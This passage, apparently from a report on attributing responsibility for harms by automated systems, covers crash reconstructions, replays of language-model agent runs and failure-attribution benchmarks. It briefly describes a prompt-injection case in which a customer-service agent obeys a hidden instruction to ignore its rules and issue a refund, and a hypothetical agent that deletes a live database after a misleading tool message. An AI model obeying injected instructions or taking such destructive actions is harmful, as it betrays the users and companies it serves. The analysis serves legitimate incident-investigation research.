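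The number of combinations doubles with each added vehicle, so Niu and colleagues propose a shortcut. It first discards any vehicle that could not have reduced the danger by acting differently while the others acted as they did. This is close to a but-for test, and it has the same weakness. If two vehicles each do something that would cause the crash on its own, the shortcut can discard both, whereas the full calculation would divide the responsibility between them.

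### Questioning the program

All these methods require some knowledge of what the agent would have done in other circumstances. If investigators have the agent's program, they may be able to prove what it would have done. *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool called soid for this purpose. The investigator picks a moment from the program's log and specifies which inputs could have been different. The tool then runs the program with symbols in place of those inputs and records the conditions that lead to each decision. A solver, software that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true, then either finds an input that would have changed the decision or proves that none exists in the given range.

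Judson and colleagues tested soid on a simulated crash at a junction. A self-driving car without right of way detects another car signalling a right turn and enters the junction, but the other car goes straight on and they collide. The researchers trained three versions of the self-driving car. They rewarded the standard version for speed and penalised it heavily for crashes, rewarded the impatient version only for speed, and rewarded the "pathological" version mainly for crashing.

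| Question | Standard | Impatient | Pathological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the car enter the junction? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Could a different signal have kept it waiting? | Yes | No | No |
| Could a different signal and position of the other car have kept it waiting? | Yes | No | Yes |

All three cars made the same move, and it contributed to the crash in the same way each time, but the answers differ. The standard car's decision depended on the signal, which suggests a reasonable mistake. The impatient car would have gone whatever the other car did, within the range tested. The pathological car ignored the signal but would have waited if the other car had been in certain positions. These differences matter for responsibility because courts often treat accidents, recklessness and deliberate harm differently.

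The questions about signals took about eight seconds each. Questions that also varied the other car's position over a continuous range took two to five minutes, mostly because the program could follow 19 paths instead of three.

The tool examines the whole program, including the code around a trained model. In another test, a program estimated people's health risk from their height and weight. It expected metric units but received pounds and inches, so the body mass index it calculated was far too low, and it classified a high-risk person as low-risk. The solver took about four seconds to confirm that some other weight would have led to a high-risk result. A method that examined only the trained model would have found nothing wrong, because the model correctly handled the numbers it received. The purchasing agent that misread kilograms as pounds would present the same difficulty.

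The proofs cover the car's decision but not what would have happened on the road afterwards, so proving that a different signal would have kept the car waiting does not prove that there would have been no crash. The 2023 version of soid also requires a program that always gives the same output for the same input, and it does not support deep neural networks, so it cannot analyse an agent built on a large language model.

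Investigators who have only a record of an agent's behaviour may also be unable to tell what it would do in new conditions. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that an agent has an internal model of the world and chooses the action that this model predicts will work best. In one of their examples, a medical AI has learned exactly how two treatments affect its patients. Doctors then want to use it for people who take another drug that changes their blood pressure. Two internal models fit everything the AI has done so far but favour different treatments for the new patients. The record shows only that the predicted advantage of one treatment over the other is between -0.4 and 0.8, on a scale from -1 to 1.

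In a similar result about harm, Bellot and colleagues prove that an AI system's behaviour alone does not reveal how much harm its internal model predicts from its decisions. Logs and bills may therefore show that a deletion by an agent cost a company $100,000, but not whether the agent's internal model predicted the loss.

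## Reconstructing and simulating crashes of automated vehicles

The tool that Judson and colleagues built could prove what a car's software would have done at a junction, but not whether the cars would still have collided. Crash investigators can test this by using sensor data and physical evidence to work out how everyone moved, replacing one vehicle's behaviour with that of a reference driver, and recalculating the outcome. If the collision no longer happens, the original behaviour was a but-for cause of it, relative to the reference driver. If the collision still happens but at a lower speed, the original behaviour made it worse.

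The basic calculation is simple. A car travelling at speed v, whose driver takes t seconds to react and then brakes at a constant rate a, needs this distance to stop:

distance = v·t + v²/(2a)

Suppose a pedestrian steps out 40 metres ahead of a car travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph), and braking slows the car by 8.3 metres per second every second. A driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds stops after 39 metres, just short of the pedestrian, but one who takes a full second needs 44 metres and hits the pedestrian at about 18 mph. Changing the assumed reaction time by a quarter of a second can therefore change whether a crash counts as avoidable.

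### Waymo's simulations of fatal crashes

Waymo has applied the method to crashes between human road users. *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) started from all 107 fatal crashes between 2008 and 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, where the company later ran driverless taxis. An outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 of them from police reports, photographs, witness statements and the cars' own data recorders. The researchers left out vehicles and roads that Waymo's software did not handle, which reduced the sample to 72 crashes. They then put the software in place of one driver at a time, in 91 simulations.

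In 52 of these, the software replaced the driver who had made the first unexpected move, for example by running a red light, and it avoided every crash. That result was almost guaranteed, because a car programmed to obey signals and speed limits will not repeat a drunk driver's mistake. The other 39 simulations are more informative, because the software had to respond to someone else's mistake. It avoided 32 of those crashes (82%). In 20 cases it slowed early enough to need no emergency action, and in three another vehicle hit it from behind, which it could not have prevented. The remaining 16 required hard braking or swerving.

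In a follow-up, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) compared the software with a reference driver in those 16 emergencies. The reference driver, a model called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), represents someone who is sober and always watching the danger, which no real driver manages all the time. Its reaction time starts when another road user first does something surprising, and is longer if the danger becomes clear gradually. It then brakes as hard as people do in real crashes and near-crashes, with or without swerving.

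| Result in the 16 emergencies | Waymo's software | Attentive-driver model |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions avoided | 12 (75%) | 10 (62.5%) |
| Reduction in the risk of serious injury | 93% | 84% |

The software did better mainly because it reacted sooner. All six crashes that the model failed to avoid involved someone turning left across the car's path, and in three of them the model had not begun to brake or swerve before impact. The software had a lower injury risk in all six. But it avoided only two more collisions than the model, too small a difference to establish how the two would compare in other crashes.

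The model also takes over only when the emergency begins, starting at the speed and position Waymo's software had reached. The comparison therefore tests reactions but not how the car approached the emergency. In one simulation, the attentive model did slightly worse than the real driver did in the original fatal crash. The real driver had been travelling just below the speed limit, while the model started at the software's speed, which was exactly at the limit. An investigator who suspects that a car approached too fast needs a reference model that takes over earlier.

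Scanlon and colleagues mostly left out other traffic and simulated only one version of each crash, although the evidence was much better for some crashes than for others. They point out that investigators could instead simulate a range of plausible reconstructions. If the attentive driver avoided the collision in 70 of 100 equally plausible versions, the probability of necessity relative to that baseline would be 70%. That figure would be more useful to a court than a yes or no.

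The original crashes involved only human road users, so the study estimates how many of them the software would have prevented. It does not identify which of Waymo's own crashes an attentive driver would have avoided. Investigators could identify these by simulating Waymo's crashes with the same model, as Scanlon and colleagues also suggest.

### When the developer builds the simulator

Scanlon and all three co-authors worked for Waymo, which also built the simulator, the software under test and the reference driver. Axios' *Waymo study* (2021) described the earlier simulations as "intended to prove" that the company's robot drivers were safer than humans. Waymo also uses the attentive-driver model as a pass mark when testing its own software. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), the company sets how strict that test is by choosing the model's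 response time. In the 40-metre example, a slightly slower reference driver would have made a failure look unavoidable.

Some features of the study reduce this concern. The engineers who reconstructed the crashes did not know who would use their work or why. The simulations also assumed unusually long computing delays, which put Waymo's software at a disadvantage. Even so, outsiders could not repeat the study without that software. The results published in 2026 also match those in a version with a 2022 copyright date, so they describe software from several years ago.

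Outside investigators could address the objection by settling on the reference driver before they see the crash and running it themselves on the developer's logs. They would still depend on the developer for an accurate record of what the sensors detected.

### Three stages of the Cruise collision

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her along the road. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. Cruise (2024) released a redacted version of Exponent's report and a law firm's review of how the company had dealt with regulators. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) independently examines both documents.

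| Seconds before or after the robotaxi hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| -7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk against the signal |
| -2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 21.7 mph |
| -0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet short of the point of impact for the car |
| -0.25 | The robotaxi's software orders braking and steering, at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| +0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
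| +1.78 | It stops |
| +1.83 | It starts moving again and drags her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph |
| +8.8 | It stops for good |

The timeline shows the order of events more clearly than it shows which event caused each injury. A worker at the scene photographed a trail of blood and saw pieces of skin two to three car lengths from where the robotaxi finally stopped. Together with the 20 feet of dragging, this is good evidence that some of her wounds came from the last stage. A broken bone would be harder to attribute to one stage, because the Nissan, the robotaxi's bumper and its wheel could each have caused one. To determine the cause of such injuries, investigators need medical evidence as well as vehicle data.

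The law firm's review stresses that the accident would not have happened but for the Nissan's driver. That is true of all three stages, so it does not help distinguish them. To determine the robotaxi's contribution, investigators have to ask what would have changed if the robotaxi had responded differently after the Nissan hit the pedestrian.

Exponent addressed that question by calculating stopping distances and reaction times. It found that the robotaxi would have avoided her completely if its software had ordered braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact. She landed in its lane 0.78 seconds before impact, so software that waited for her to land would have had to order braking immediately. But the Nissan had hit her 2.1 seconds before she landed, in view of the robotaxi's camera, so software that responded to that collision would have had 2.1 seconds to order braking. Exponent nevertheless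 concluded that the robotaxi might have been unable to avoid her even if it had reacted to that collision, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.78-second figure.

For a human driver, Exponent allowed two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, plus 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake to a stop. The total is at least 3.1 seconds, longer than the 2.9 seconds between the two collisions, so Exponent concluded that a reasonable driver would probably have hit her too. This comparison is a little too strict, because a car that is braking takes longer to reach her. If a human could brake as effectively as the robotaxi, anyone who responded to the Nissan's collision within about 2.1 seconds would have stopped in time. Exponent's conclusion holds for most of its range of reaction times, but not for the quickest drivers. Braking later might still have made the impact less severe, though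 Exponent did not calculate by how much.

Koopman mainly objects that Exponent kept changing the baseline. Exponent treated the robotaxi as a highly capable machine that could predict when the pedestrian would be clear when it assessed the acceleration towards the crosswalk, but compared it with a human who could not have reacted so fast when it assessed the failure to stop. Koopman also notes that the robotaxi sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, although California law requires drivers to slow down for pedestrians in a crosswalk. A driver who had approached slowly would have been further back when she fell. Exponent's calculations and Waymo's attentive-driver model both start too late to include that difference.

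The dragging is much easier to attribute. The software misclassified the crash as a side collision, and it was programmed to respond to side collisions by pulling over instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but because of an error in its map, the software treated that lane as unsuitable. Correcting either mistake would probably have kept the car still. The faulty map was a background condition that influenced the decision to move, much like the false stock count in the copper example.

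Exponent and Koopman agree that the reference driver for this stage, an attentive person, would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking what had happened. Compared with that driver, the software's decision to pull over caused all of the dragging and every resulting injury.

### One probable cause in the Uber investigation

Investigators do not always try to divide the harm among its causes. On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car had a human operator to watch the road and take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

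The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed the software not to brake hard in an emergency and relied on the operator to do so. The operator was looking down towards her phone, looked up about one second before impact, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

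The board found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone had distracted her. Contributing factors at Uber were poor assessment of safety risks, ineffective supervision of operators, and too little protection against the tendency to stop paying attention when a machine is driving. The board traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the state transport department's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle tests.

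The board assigns no percentages to these. It does not assign fault, and federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Its purpose is to prevent accidents, and a list of causes is more useful for that than percentages. For example, Uber can improve its supervision of operators whether poor supervision accounts for 10% or 40% of the death.

Choosing a single probable cause still involves a judgement about the baseline. The board's statement of causes does not include the software's failure to recognise Herzberg, although that failure was arguably as necessary to the crash as the operator's distraction. The board regarded the software as experimental and likely to fail. In effect, it treated the software's errors as a background condition and asked whether Uber had prepared for them and why the safeguards had not worked. It would be much harder to treat the same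 error as a background condition in a finished product sold without a human supervisor.

The board found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the force of the impact. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the board its later software would have identified her and started braking more than four seconds before impact. This suggests the sensors had collected enough information. Uber's claim is weaker evidence about what the company should have built by 2018, because its engineers revised the software after they knew about the crash.

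### The jury's percentages in *Benavides v. Tesla*

In a lawsuit for damages, someone may have to quantify responsibility. *Benavides v. Tesla* arose from a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on April 25, 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. He bent down to look for a phone he had dropped, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (Insurance Journal, 2026). It hit a parked vehicle and two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

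In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash and the driver 67% responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports awards against Tesla of $19.5 million in compensation for Benavides' estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages.

A reconstruction can test whether the crash would have happened if McGee had watched the road, or if Tesla had designed the car differently. But the jury's percentages, including the 33%, express its view of how much responsibility each party should bear. Like the shares for the deleted database and its missing backups, they are not physical measurements.

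Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside in February 2026, saying that the trial evidence more than supported it, and Tesla has appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending in the Eleventh Circuit. Its latest entry is from July 9, 2026, when the Chamber, a business lobby, asked the court to throw out the verdict, arguing partly that it would force carmakers to adopt safety features that are not standard. This dispute is about the baseline, since a car with only the usual features might have crashed in the same way.

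The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the judges to reverse the verdict or order a new trial. If the judges uphold Tesla's liability, the three states want the punitive damages cut to three times the compensation, as Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports. None of these requests depends on measuring Tesla's causal contribution more precisely.

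### Why crashes suit this method

Crash investigators can work out what would have happened if a car had been driven differently, because the same laws of motion apply whether a person or software is driving. Once they know the car's speed, its distance from an obstacle and the grip of its tyres, they can calculate where it would have stopped if it had braked at a given moment. Automated vehicles also record much of the data investigators need. Exponent could time the Cruise robotaxi's movements to within hundredths of a second and compare its camera footage with its software's interpretation of events.

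The simulation also has to cover only a short period. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes earlier simulations of what would have happened if human test drivers had not taken over from the software. A car that followed a different path would have made other drivers brake or swerve, so Waymo had to model their reactions too. This was feasible for the few seconds after a takeover but would have been much harder over a long period. In the Flash Crash, by contrast, thousands of traders kept responding to one another for over half an hour.

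Recordings of real emergencies provide evidence of how quickly attentive people react and how hard they brake. Experts still disagree about details such as reaction time, which is fixed in United Nations rules for automated lane-keeping systems but varies with the situation in Waymo's model. But they broadly agree about what an attentive driver is trying to do, and they can check their assumptions against real driving. An investigator of the copper purchase would have no ready-made model of a buyer to use as a reference.

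## Replaying logged runs of language-model agents

The copper buyer was software, so investigators may not need a model of it if they can rerun it. In counterfactual replay, they restore a logged run to an earlier state, change one thing, let the agent continue, and then check whether the outcome changes. The method suits agents built on language models, which are too complex for a tool like soid to analyse but can often be restarted from a saved point.

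Suppose an AI agent maintains a company's databases. A tool returns an error message that wrongly describes a live customer database as an expired test copy, and the agent deletes the database. The company wants to know whether the message caused the deletion or the agent would have deleted it anyway.

### Restoring the run and changing one thing

The investigators proceed in four steps:

1. They restore everything the agent's choice depended on at a point just before the message arrived. This includes the version of the language model, the prompt (the instructions and other text the model receives), the settings, the agent's stored memory, and the environment of files, databases and tools.
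2. They let the agent continue from that point many times with nothing changed, and count the deletions.
3. They return to the same point, change one element, such as the error message, and run the agent many times again.
4. They compare the two deletion rates.

The environment is usually the hardest part to restore. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) distinguishes a live rerun, in which the agent calls its real tools again, from a controlled replay in a frozen environment. In a live rerun, the outcome may change because the tools now return different results. A controlled replay needs more than the recorded tool results, because an agent that takes a new path will make calls that are not in the record. A working copy of the database can handle those calls, but the investigators must reset it after every run.

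Some replay tools take the model's replies from the record as well. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) points out that this can reconstruct a run faithfully even if the live model is unpredictable, as long as the record includes every reply and outside input that affected the run. *Chronicle* (2026) reproduced each of six recorded failures identically 20 times without calling a model. Developers can use such a tool to check whether a repair to the code around the model would have stopped the incident. But a recorded reply cannot show how the model would have answered a different message, so investigators have to run the model itself to test a change to the message.

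A restored run can diverge from the original if the snapshot omits something that affects later steps. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 runs partway through and restored them. They replaced the language model with a fixed procedure, so only the tools were random, failing 5% of the time in one test and 20% in another. The restored snapshots matched the originals exactly, but the restored runs then diverged from the original ones in 9 of 24 cases at the lower failure rate and 20 of 24 at the higher. The snapshots had not recorded the position in the random number sequence, which determined when the tools failed. When the researchers saved that position too, all 24 runs matched.

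Copies restored from the same snapshot always agreed with each other, so comparing replays only with other replays would not have exposed any mismatch with the original run. Investigators should also compare unedited replays with the original log. A commercial language model usually can't be expected to match the log exactly, but the replayed agent should at least take each kind of action about as often as it does in live use. Pakhomov and Nijkamp reviewed several replay methods for agents and found no such measurement reported for any of them.

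The starting point of the replay also matters. Suppose the false message had first led the agent to switch off the backups. If investigators removed the message from the agent's history but left the backups off, they would be testing a situation that could not have arisen without the message. They avoid this by restoring the run to a moment before the message arrived.

### Why one rerun proves little

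A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It gives every possible next token a probability, and a sampler uses these probabilities to pick one at random. A different token early on can lead to a different action later. Most models have a temperature setting that controls this randomness, but even setting it to zero does not make a commercial model fully repeatable. Shah (2026) explains in *Causal Agent Replay* that rounding errors vary with the number of requests a provider processes together, and that some current models may not let users set the temperature at all.

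Suppose the database agent deletes the data in 30% of unedited replays. An investigator removes the message, reruns the agent once and sees no deletion. The chance of seeing no deletion was 70% if the message made no difference, and 98% if removing it cuts the deletion rate to 2%. The result is therefore only 1.4 times as likely in the second case as in the first, so it is weak evidence that the message mattered.

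Trying several changes until one works makes the problem worse. *CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as responsible if at least one of several proposed replacements turns failure into success. If the run would fail only 30% of the time when repeated without changes, three irrelevant replacements would produce at least one success 97% of the time. Comparing failure rates over many runs avoids this mistake.

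### Sixty deletions in 200 replays

In the invented example, the investigators run the agent 200 times with the message and 200 times without it. They then repeat both sets of runs with a more cautious agent.

| Agent | Error message | Deletions in 200 replays | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Present | 60 | 30% | 24% to 37% |
| Original | Removed | 4 | 2% | 0.8% to 5.0% |
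| Cautious | Present | 6 | 3% | 1.4% to 6.4% |
| Cautious | Removed | 2 | 1% | 0.3% to 3.6% |

The intervals use Wilson's formula, which works well for rates near zero. For the original agent, the estimated probability of necessity, the chance that the deletion would not have happened without the message, is

(0.30 - 0.02) / 0.30 = 0.93

With only 200 replays of each kind, sampling error alone leaves a range of about 0.82 to 0.98.

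The estimate applies to the real incident only if the replays restored that afternoon's conditions well enough for the real run to count as a typical unedited run. Removing the message must also have changed nothing else that matters. For example, removing text shortens the agent's history, so a good further test is to replace the message with a harmless one of the same length. The estimate also assumes monotonicity, meaning here that the message never prevents a deletion. If it sometimes does, 0.93 is only a minimum.

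The investigators can test the agent's policy (how it chooses its actions) in the same way. With the message present, the cautious agent deletes the data in 3% of replays. The original agent's policy therefore has a probability of necessity of (0.30 - 0.03) / 0.30 = 0.90 relative to the cautious agent's.

The message and the policy can both be necessary, just as the copper loss required both the surplus order and the price fall. The last row of the table shows how strongly their effects depend on each other. The cautious agent deletes the data in 1% of replays without the message and 3% with it. The original agent deletes the data in 2% of replays without the message. If the two effects simply added, the original agent would delete the data in 4% of replays with the message, but the actual rate is 30%. The other 26 percentage points arise only when the original agent receives the misleading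 message.

The toolmaker and the agent's vendor can therefore each correctly blame the other. The second comparison also depends on which cautious agent the investigators choose. An agent that refused to delete anything would easily pass this test, so the investigators should check that the substitute still deletes databases that really have expired.

Researchers have used similar comparisons to measure the effect of background conditions. In an experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe, coding agents tried to fix a series of bugs in the same software. They fixed 58.9% of the bugs when researchers reset the code to a correct state before each one, but only 36.5% when they inherited the code left by earlier repairs. Blaming each failure on the agent's latest decision would have missed the effect of the inherited code.

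### Finding the moment of decision

Sometimes investigators do not know which part of a run to change. Shah gives the example of a customer-service agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to ignore its rules and pay a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to pay, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The refund command only carried out a decision the agent had already made, even though it seems the obvious step to change.

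For each step in a run, Shah's method keeps everything before that step and repeatedly lets the same agent choose again and continue. This also lets the agent remake every later decision. Suppose the agent paid the refund in the logged run but would pay it only half the time. Restarting from the order lookup lowers the refund rate from 100% to 50%, even though the lookup was irrelevant, because the agent decides about the refund again. Shah therefore selects the latest step from which a restart still changes the outcome.

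This rule finds the point where the agent committed itself, but not necessarily what influenced it. The hidden instruction arrived earlier and was not one of the agent's actions, so to test its effect, an investigator has to run another set of replays without it. Shah checked the method on two artificial problems with known answers. It recovered the decisive step in one and the two jointly responsible steps in the other. These problems are a sensible first test, but much easier than a real incident.

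### Holding the luck fixed

A probability of 0.93 applies to deletions like this one, but the company may want to know whether this particular run would have left the data intact without the message. To find out, investigators would have to replay the run with the message removed and all the sampler's random numbers unchanged.

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, do this with a sampler called Gumbel-max. For each possible token, it draws a random number from a bell-like curve named after the mathematician Emil Gumbel. It then picks the token with the highest total:

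log(probability of the token) + random number

This method selects each token with exactly the probability the model gives it, and fixing the random numbers makes the choice deterministic. Suppose a model gives token A a probability of 60% and token B 40%, and the sampler picks A. If a change to the prompt raises A to 70% and lowers B to 30%, the same random numbers will pick A again. A rerun with new random numbers would pick B 30% of the time.

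Chatzi and colleagues had a small language model write a story about a sea captain called Lyra, then changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence. When they reran the model with new random numbers, the story soon diverged from the original. Reusing the original random numbers kept the story close to the original for longer, but it still diverged and ended happily instead of sadly.

In that run, the name was a but-for cause of the sad ending, although nobody would expect stories about captains called Lyra to end sadly more often. Similarly, the trolley's speed in *Berry* put the car under the falling tree by coincidence. An investigator who holds the random sampling fixed may likewise find that renaming a file would have prevented the deletion of the database. Comparing deletion rates over many ordinary replays with and without the original file name can show whether that name makes deletions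 more likely in general.

Using the same random numbers in the runs being compared makes comparisons more efficient. Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *Same Luck, Different Choice*, used this method to train agents that answer questions by searching a fixed collection of documents. They replaced one decision at a time and compared the outcomes to judge whether the decision had helped or hurt. This judgement was wrong 21.7% of the time with independent reruns and 6.9% of the time with shared random numbers. The method relies on tools that always return the same answer to the same query, which is true of a fixed document collection but not of most systems that agents use at work.

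A deeper problem is that different random mechanisms can produce the same rates but imply different answers about a particular case, as *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019) explains. Suppose the database agent's choice depends on one random number between 0 and 1. Under one mechanism, the agent deletes the data if the number is below 0.30 with the message, or below 0.02 without it. A few of the deletions made with the message would then have happened without it, and the probability of necessity is 0.93. Under another mechanism, the agent deletes the data if the number is below 0.30 with the message, or above 0.98 without it. The rates are still 30% and 2%, but none of the deletions made with the message would have happened without it, so the probability of necessity is 1.

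Ordinary replays cannot distinguish these mechanisms, however many are run. A record of the sampler and its random numbers could, but commercial providers do not normally give customers one. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) describes how to infer random numbers that fit text a model has already written, but this method assumes that the sampler worked like Gumbel-max.

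For agents, it may be better to preserve an action's meaning than its tokens. In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) imagine a game in which an agent meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. If it had met a lion instead, option 2 would have meant facing the animal. Reusing the random numbers makes the agent more likely to pick "2" again, although its first choice suggested caution. Pona and colleagues instead carry over the meaning of the action, such as whether it was cautious. This usually gave more consistent results in their tests, but someone has to decide which aspect of the action matters.

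Chance conditions in an agent's surroundings also affect its results. Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (*Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, 2026) studied an agent that configures a mobile phone network, and asked what would have happened if the operator had worded a request differently. They used the logged results to infer the network conditions at the time, then simulated the reworded request under those conditions. Over 100 tests, the average error in the predicted network speeds was 0.15, compared with 0.28 for an ordinary rerun on the system itself. However, that system was also a simulation, and the researchers' simulator was a simplified version of it. Inferring the state of a real network would probably be harder.

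### Finding the decisive error by reading the log

Replaying every suspicious step hundreds of times can take a lot of computation, so researchers have tested whether language models can find the decisive error just by reading the log. The standard test is Who&When, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2025. It contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents, 58 from systems that people designed and 126 from systems that an algorithm assembled. Human experts labelled the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, meaning the earliest error whose correction would have led to success. The experts applied this but-for test by judgement, without rerunning the agents.

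*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which one agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12. Another agent makes the decisive error at step 16, when it overlooks the film *Demon Slayer* while comparing two lists, so at step 19 the team reports five shared films instead of six.

In the original tests, the best method for each task identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the decisive step in only 14.2%. Results have improved greatly since then. Deng and colleagues first map how each step used information from earlier ones, then have a language model trace errors through the map. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) has a model explore a similar map while checking it against the log.

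Deng and colleagues also used 300 text runs from *Who&When Pro*, a larger successor with 12,326 failures. Its creators replayed the start of a successful run exactly and then inserted an error, so they knew where the failure began.

| Method | Test cases | Responsible agent | Decisive step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best original methods (2025) | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Bakish and colleagues | Who&When, algorithm-assembled systems | 71.2% | 55.2% |
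| Bakish and colleagues | Who&When, human-designed systems | 63.8% | 29.3% |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When, all 184 cases | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When Pro, text subset | 85.4% | 80.3% |

Better models account for part of the progress. On the algorithm-assembled cases, Anthropic's Sonnet 4 found 20.6% of the decisive steps from the raw log, and its newer Opus 5 found 46.4%. With the map, the two models scored almost the same, at 54.0% and 55.2%.

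The decisive step remains hard to find in the runs from human-designed systems. On these runs, *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) compared GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, with a simple program that looked for error words, repetition and drift away from the task. Each found 17.2% of the decisive steps, while always choosing the last step found 12.1%. Even the best-performing method on all 184 cases misses the labelled step almost half the time. An investigator can reasonably use such a method to choose which steps to replay, but not to name the cause of an incident.

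### Are human labels a sound standard?

These scores measure agreement with human labels, and the experts who write such labels often disagree. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts examine 289 runs and mark every step they thought had led to failure. All three experts marked 16.2% of the flagged steps, only two marked 27.8%, and only one marked the other 56.1%. Part of the disagreement is about the baseline. One expert may expect the agents to search the web first, while another thinks it equally sensible to start by writing code.

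The experts in that study could mark as many steps as they liked, which leaves more room for disagreement than choosing one. Other projects have had higher agreement. For *CUADebug* (2026), which covers agents that operate a computer through its screen, annotators were trained to trace each failure to its earliest cause. They chose exactly the same step in 85.8% of cases before any discussion. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement of 0.72 on the responsible agent and 0.64 on the step, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

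Annotators also need enough information to identify the cause of a failure. Who&When records what each agent wrote but not everything it received. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of Who&When cases, developers could not reliably identify the cause from such logs. In their own collection of 220 failures, giving a language model the missing inputs and system details raised its accuracy in identifying the decisive step from 17% to 30%.

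Some labels mix causation with responsibility. If one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent lets it through, Chen and colleagues label the checker's step as decisive. Correcting either step could have prevented the failure, so both are but-for causes. The label reflects a judgement about whose job it was to stop the error. This may be useful to a developer, but it does not show that the invented fact mattered less.

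Even perfect agreement would not prove that a label is right. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that someone reading a finished log cannot tell what caused a failure from what merely accompanied it. They examined 9,199 successful attacks on AI agents, of which 84.9% had arrived through replies from online services. The test's designers had used this route in 84.6% of the tasks that could be classified, so the high share of attacks does not show that agents are especially weak at handling such replies.

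Replay could correct mistaken labels, but the usual scoring would count the correction as an error. When Chen and colleagues let a model rerun the system to test its guesses, its accuracy in identifying the decisive step rose only from 30.3% to 33.3%. They scored the answers against human labels, so this small gain does not measure how often replay found the true cause.

Labels are much more reliable when researchers insert the errors themselves, as in *Who&When Pro*. *AgenTracer* combines inserted errors with counterfactual replay to label failures automatically. But inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. Deng and colleagues' much higher score on *Who&When Pro* could reflect easier errors, better labels or both. For real incidents, the best standard would probably be human-labelled failures in which researchers had also corrected each suspected step and rerun the agent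 many times.

### What investigators cannot restore

Replay requires the original model, which may no longer be available. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agent runs, notes that providers change their models and route requests to different models without notice. If a provider withdraws the database agent's model before the investigation begins, replays with its successor test a different agent. They can show whether the same message would mislead the new model, which helps prevent another deletion, but they are weak evidence about the old one. A company that runs an openly available model on its own computers can keep a copy and avoid this problem.

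Outside systems are also hard to reproduce. Investigators can copy a company's database, but not a supplier's website or the stock market as it stood during the original run. They also cannot safely run 200 replays with live tools if each replay might pay a refund or send an email. Shah's demonstrations use imitation tools and do not cover real tools with side effects. An imitation is adequate if the agent only needs a simple answer from it, such as whether a file exists, but it is much less convincing if the outcome depends on how a whole market would have responded.

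People's reactions can greatly change the result. Suppose the agent deletes the database in four of the 200 replays without the error message, and in another 50 it asks a manager for permission to delete it. If the manager would always have refused, the deletion rate stays at 2% and the probability of necessity at 0.93. If the manager would always have agreed, the rate rises to 27% and the probability of necessity falls to 0.10. A language model could play the manager, but as with the copper order, the manager's past answers are better evidence. Without those answers, investigators should report both probabilities.

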